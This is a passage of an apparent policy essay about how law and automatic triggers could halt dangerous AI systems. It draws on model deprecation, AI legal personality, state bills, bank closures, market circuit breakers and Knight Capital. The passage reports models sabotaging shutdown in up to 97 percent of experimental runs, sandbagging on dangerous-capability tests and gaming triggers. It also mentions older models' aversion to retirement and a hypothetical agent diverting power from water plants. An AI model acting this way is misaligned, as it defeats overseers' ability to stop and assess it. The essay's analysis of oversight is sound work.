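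Anthropic did more for Claude Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. It also gave the model a newsletter, because the model had asked for somewhere to publish its reflections. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it keeps running.

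When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it left the model available to software developers, which required keeping the weights. That product decision did not commit OpenAI to preserving them. Users often misread announcements of such removals. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* points out that a model removed from an app often remains available elsewhere.

Some critics think the companies should go further. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, calls some retirements acts of disrespect toward the models. In the group's data, many older Claude models appear strongly averse to retirement, and newer ones much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. But training could produce either answer. Anthropic concedes that the context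 of an interview can bias what a model says about itself, and that bias would be just as much of a problem in a courtroom.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom worries about the opposite mistake, preserving a model that should be deleted. In *On model weight preservation*, he imagines Anthropic shutting down a model that proved dangerously good at something like building biological weapons. Someone might steal the weights, or another AI system might smuggle them out. If the danger is severe enough, he thinks Anthropic should break its promise to preserve the weights and delete them.

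A promise to preserve every model can't be absolute. But the risk of keeping a model depends on how well its weights are guarded, and a few weeks offline under heavy guard is much safer than years on an ordinary company server. That leaves time for at least a short hearing before deletion, unless the weights are already leaking, in which case deleting the original would not stop the copies.

### Rights with conditions attached

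Scholars who favor limited legal rights for AI often have practical reasons. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* summarizes several of their proposals. Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat legal personality as a "flexible bundle of obligations" that lawmakers can adjust to the situation. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents could own assets, which a court could seize to pay for damage the agents had done. These proposals don't depend on settling whether AI is conscious, and they are compatible with stopping a system first and hearing its representative later.

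The 2026 proposal would give legal personality to a company that an AI system runs, not to the system itself. A human-controlled holding company would own that company, bear ultimate liability, and could veto its decisions or shut the system down. A pilot version is under development in Cyprus.

Some of the conditions, such as the immediate loss of autonomy for a crime, resemble the grounds for receivership. Others are closer to the slow process for ending a bank's deposit insurance. For example, several well-founded complaints about harmful activities would lead to an investigation before any suspension. The procedure for ending the arrangement does not include a hearing for the AI system.

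Defenders of such a scheme could borrow Justice Jackson's argument that Long Beach accepted its charter with the conditions attached. The argument would be weaker for an AI system than for a savings association, because the system would have had no say in whether to accept the terms. The human in control also has a conflict of interest. The holding company pays if the system does harm, so it may shut the system down on weak evidence, unless the system is profitable enough that the company would rather keep it running.

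The proposal separates legal agency, which lawmakers can revoke, from moral status, which they can't. According to the proposal, wrongly treating a conscious system as an object could cause serious and irreversible suffering, while the opposite mistake mostly wastes money and adds bureaucracy. That comparison leaves out the harm most relevant to a shutdown. If officials wrongly believed that a dangerous system had a right to a hearing first, people might die during the hearing.

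The best-known objection to legal personality for AI is that companies would use it to avoid liability. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant made this case in 2017, when the European Parliament was considering "electronic persons", and their argument contributed to the idea's failure. Making the holding company liable is a reasonable answer, as long as it has enough money to pay.

### States that deny AI any rights

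American legislators have mostly moved against legal personality for AI. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states since 2022 that would deny AI legal personality, declare it non-conscious or do something related. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs. Tennessee's, which became law in April 2026, excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the word "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy.

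The sponsors' reasons vary. In Tennessee, they pointed to robots serving as chief executives and chatbots on election ballots (Tennessee House Republican Caucus (2026), *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*). An Oklahoma sponsor told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Others worry that companies will blame their software. A Kentucky bill would make clear that nobody can use AI to avoid criminal liability (James (2026), *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Ohio's sponsor argued on religious grounds that moral agency comes from bearing God's image.

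The worry about liability is the most persuasive of these, though a law could make developers responsible without deciding what an AI system is. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* describes bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin that go much further and declare AI systems "non-sentient". A legislature can't settle by vote whether something has experiences, even though it can decide who may sue.

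The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But it cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. None of the state laws it examined expires or requires a scientific review. It suggests that these laws lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, which would keep the present rule for now but require legislators to reconsider it. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court on other grounds, and the case was pending in June 2026.

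These laws do not make an AI system much easier to shut down, because they deny AI systems a right they never had and do not affect the developer's property or contracts. A Tennessee company that receives a shutdown order today has as strong a claim to a hearing as it had before the state redefined "person".

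## Can a legal order stop an AI system fast enough?

Holding the hearing after a shutdown removes only one source of delay. A legal order can still stop an AI system in time if the danger builds over days, or perhaps hours. If it builds in seconds, no official can react quickly enough, so the law has to require in advance that the system stop automatically.

### Where the time goes

Stopping a dangerous system takes five steps:

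- Detection: someone notices that something is wrong.
- Decision: a person with authority concludes that the system has to stop.
- Transmission: the order reaches whoever can carry it out.
- Execution: the system stops.
- Confirmation: someone checks that it has stopped.

Two government actions and one company's halt system show how much the times vary:

| | Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 | Anthropic's two models, June 2026 | OpenAI's halt system for research |
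|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The run grew during Thursday | Amazon reported a problem on Thursday evening | Not included in OpenAI's figure |
| Decision | Thursday night | By 1 p.m. on Friday | Not included |
| Transmission | Friday, during business hours | Formal order at 5:21 p.m. | Up to 35 seconds, including execution |
| Execution | The same day | By about 10 p.m. | Included above |
| Confirmation | Easy, because the FDIC took over the bank | Users could see that they had lost access | No published time |

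Each government action took about a day from the first clear alarm. OpenAI's system is more than two thousand times faster, but only for two of the five steps. OpenAI took four days to trace the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

Bank law saves time mainly by shortening the decision to close a bank. Examiners already know the bank, the 2 percent rule sets the point at which they must act, and the FDIC has often spent weeks preparing a sale. The law also postpones the hearing until after the closure, which can save two months or more. Postponing the hearing for AI systems would only require a change in the law, but preparing for faster decisions would take years of work, because officials would have to know the important systems before anything went wrong.

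Even well-prepared officials can take days to decide. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the European regulator followed on 12 March and the American regulator on 13 March, according to Perez. The American order took effect immediately, before anyone had established why two of the planes had crashed, but it let planes already in the air land as planned.

Getting a shutdown order to the right people is harder for an AI agent than for a bank, because different companies may control the six places where Perez thinks someone could halt the agent. Whoever receives the order also has to check that it is genuine. In one case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

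Carrying out the order may also take longer if the system resists. In experiments that Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task, even when researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. These situations were artificial, and nobody knows how often models would do this in ordinary use. An operator can still cut off the program that carries out the model's instructions, whatever the model writes.

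### Stock markets that halt themselves

Stock exchanges have used automatic halts for decades. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent in a day, and the next year the financial industry adopted rules for pausing the whole market, as Connault, in *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1*, recounts. Traders call these rules circuit breakers. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* gives the current thresholds, which depend on how far the S&P 500 index has fallen since the previous day's close:

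| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20 percent | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

A separate rule for individual shares bans trades outside a price band set around the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

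People chose all these numbers in advance, when they had time to argue about them. A computer then only has to compare a price with a threshold, so the decision takes almost no time.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 a sudden fall in share prices briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion of market value, NBC5 reported. The fall did not trigger the market-wide trading halts, which at the time required a 10 percent drop in the Dow, but a much narrower automatic pause did take effect.

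*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' timeline. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, bets on the future level of the S&P 500 worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price, so heavier trading made it sell faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers were offering to take less than 1 percent as many contracts as they had that morning.

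At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini contract for five seconds. The software does this when a chain of automatic orders would push the price outside a set range, then 6 index points for the E-mini, or roughly half a percent. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the fall.

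CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to put in new orders. The timing supports this, although the company was praising its own system and one episode cannot prove much. No official could have stepped in that quickly. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, regulators published their findings on 30 September, almost five months later. (The CFTC is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures.)

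But the pause covered only one product. The fund company's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier. An order to stop one AI agent could likewise leave running any other programs the agent had already triggered.

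### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new software on Knight's eight order-sending servers missed one, which still contained old, faulty code. On 1 August 2012, that code kept trading because it no longer registered when it had filled a customer's order.

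Knight had received 212 customer orders, but in 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost it over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the malfunction.

Knight could have detected the problem earlier. From 8:01 a.m. its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring program did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm when the account exceeded it.

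The decision took even longer. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. One attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made them malfunction in the same way.

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on that account but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an automatic stop at the limit would have acted within about a second. Knight knew how to build such a stop, because it already used one for some strategies in another part of the firm.

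A 2010 regulation, the market access rule, required brokers to have controls that blocked trading orders above preset limits, so Knight's failure to use one was also illegal. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty more than 14 months after the losses, in its first case under the rule. An order from the agency that morning would almost certainly have come too late, but the required controls could have stopped the trading within a second if Knight had followed the rule.

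Legislators could require companies to install automatic stops for certain dangers, and regulators could check them before anything went wrong. This is the most promising way for the law to deal with very fast AI systems. The regulators' checks matter because a company can misjudge its own controls, as Knight's compliance staff did when they concluded that its controls satisfied the rule.

### Automatic triggers or human judgment?

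Besides being fast, an automatic trigger doesn't depend on someone deciding to use it. People often fail to use a stop that is available to them. Perez cites a study of pilots who were required to break off unstable landing approaches and try again, but did so only about 3 percent of the time. An official deciding whether to shut down a popular AI model would face more pressure to wait than those pilots did, since the company would object immediately and the harm might never happen.

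Preparation can help people act. In February 2026, a man was trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a publicity campaign. In July, the same escalator trapped a second person, and someone pressed the button within about two minutes.

Automatic triggers have the opposite fault of sometimes stopping things needlessly. When the market-wide halt was first triggered, in October 1997, the Dow had fallen only 7.2 percent, and the halt was generally thought afterwards to have been unnecessary. After the flash crash, regulators introduced halts for individual shares, but according to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*, mistaken trades sometimes triggered them. The price bands replaced these halts because the bands prevent such trades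 instead of reacting to them.

A known threshold can also change behavior before the market reaches it. Investors who expect a trading halt may sell early to avoid being trapped, and their selling can cause the halt. In a theoretical model that MIT Sloan describes, prices become much more volatile as the market approaches the threshold. China's exchanges introduced a circuit breaker in early January 2016 and abandoned it within days (Fortune, *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week*, 2020).

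The American evidence is more encouraging. Market-wide trading halts took effect four times in March 2020, and an industry study by the MWCB Working Group concluded that they had worked as intended. WFE, the stock exchanges' trade association, found that traders had held back before the halts, which counts against the theory that an approaching halt makes them rush to sell. But four halts in one month are a small sample, and the exchanges run the system that these studies praised.

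Gaming the trigger could be a worse problem with AI than with banks, because a model might recognize the trigger and stay just below it. Perez cites research in which models deliberately did poorly on tests of dangerous abilities. Companies could also adjust a model until it scored just below the trigger. Mehta would therefore base most restrictions on measurements collected over weeks or months, which are harder to manipulate than a single result, but would tighten the controls at once after one alarming test.

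Finally, stopping can be dangerous. Some trading firms' own safety limits made their programs hold back during the flash crash, which left few buyers for other people's shares, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. A worse example is the 2013 rail disaster at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, which Perez also describes. Firefighters shut down a burning locomotive on a parked oil train, as the railway's instructions directed. The engine had been supplying the air brakes, so they slowly failed, and the train rolled downhill into the town and killed 47 people.

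British passenger trains combine the two approaches. If someone pulls the alarm while the train is at a platform, the brakes apply automatically. Between stations, where stopping could strand passengers in a smoky tunnel, the alarm alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform. Rules for AI could similarly require an automatic stop for an agent that only writes software and a human decision for one that runs a power grid. But relying on a human decision is only safe if the person in charge can make it in time.

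Mehta proposes another combination, which central banks call "guided discretion". A public index would measure how quickly AI abilities were advancing across the industry. The regulator would have to respond to it publicly, but could still decide how far to tighten the rules. This would make warnings harder to ignore, though it suits changes over weeks rather than emergencies.

### When is it better to stop first?

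A simple calculation shows when officials should stop a system before they review the evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *h* the harm it would do each minute if real, *D* the harm a mistaken stop would cause, and *t* the number of minutes a sound review would take.

If officials wait for the review, the expected harm is *p* × *h* × *t*. If they stop the system at once, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *D*. Waiting is therefore worse when

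*p* × *h* × *t* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is real, the harm would be $40 million a minute, and a mistaken stop would cost $100 million. Waiting then costs an average of $2 million a minute, while stopping at once costs an average of $95 million. If a review would take more than 47.5 minutes, officials should stop the system before reviewing the case.

The answer depends heavily on how likely the danger is:

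| Probability that the danger is real | Longest review worth waiting for |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 247.5 minutes |
| 5 percent | 47.5 minutes |
| 20 percent | 10 minutes |
| 50 percent | 2.5 minutes |

The same formula applies to Knight, which lost an average of about $10 million a minute that morning. Suppose its managers had thought there was an even chance that the strange positions were a mistake, and that disconnecting a healthy system would have cost $100 million, probably a large overestimate. They should still have disconnected it unless they expected to find the cause within ten minutes.

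The formula also gives the threshold for an automatic trigger. With the original figures for harm and cost, and a review that takes four hours, a trigger would be worth having even if only one alarm in 97 were real. In practice, a company that had 96 needless shutdowns, at $100 million each, would probably find a way to disable the trigger. If the review were faster, the trigger could require stronger evidence, because fewer stops would be worth making without human judgment.

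The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The harm builds up at a steady rate. If it accelerates, or if one irreversible disaster could happen at any moment, the average per minute understates the danger of waiting for a long review.
- Stopping the system ends the harm at once and causes no new harm. This would be wrong for a model that hospitals depend on, unless they had a working fallback.
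- The review always reaches the right answer. If it sometimes clears a dangerous system, waiting is less useful than the formula suggests.
- A mistaken stop costs the same however long it lasts.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, since a company whose model is offline keeps losing money until the review ends. Suppose a mistaken stop costs $100 million at the start and another $1 million for each minute of the review. Officials should then wait for the review if it takes up to about 90 minutes, rather than 47.5. If the extra cost exceeds about $2.1 million a minute, they should always wait, because each minute of a stop then costs more on average than a minute of letting the system run.

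The numbers will rarely be this clear in a real emergency. But officials could agree beforehand on rough costs for a few types of system, as they do when they set market thresholds. During the emergency, they would then only have to estimate the probability and the likely harm.

### Where speed does not help

Even an instant order stops only the copies that its recipient controls, not published or stolen ones. Perez compares this with private images that spread online faster than a victim can get a court order. A 2025 American law requires online platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, and to look for identical copies. That helps when most viewers depend on a few large platforms, but someone can run a copied model on private computers without using a platform.

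Stopping a system also leaves its earlier effects in place. Knight still had to get rid of billions of dollars of positions after its orders stopped. Stock exchanges can cancel some obviously mistaken trades, and after the flash crash CME Group called for uniform standards for doing so. Physical damage is harder to reverse. In one of Perez's hypothetical cases, an agent diverts electricity away from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water, and the plants take days to recover after the agent is halted.

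Foreign operators are harder to reach, because an American agency usually needs another government's help to enforce an order against them. Courts also disagree about how far such orders should reach. Perez notes that Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order for Google to remove search results worldwide, while the EU's highest court declined to require worldwide removal in a different case. Google had offices and assets in many countries, but a foreign operator with no American business and its own copy of the weights could ignore an American order until its own government stepped in.
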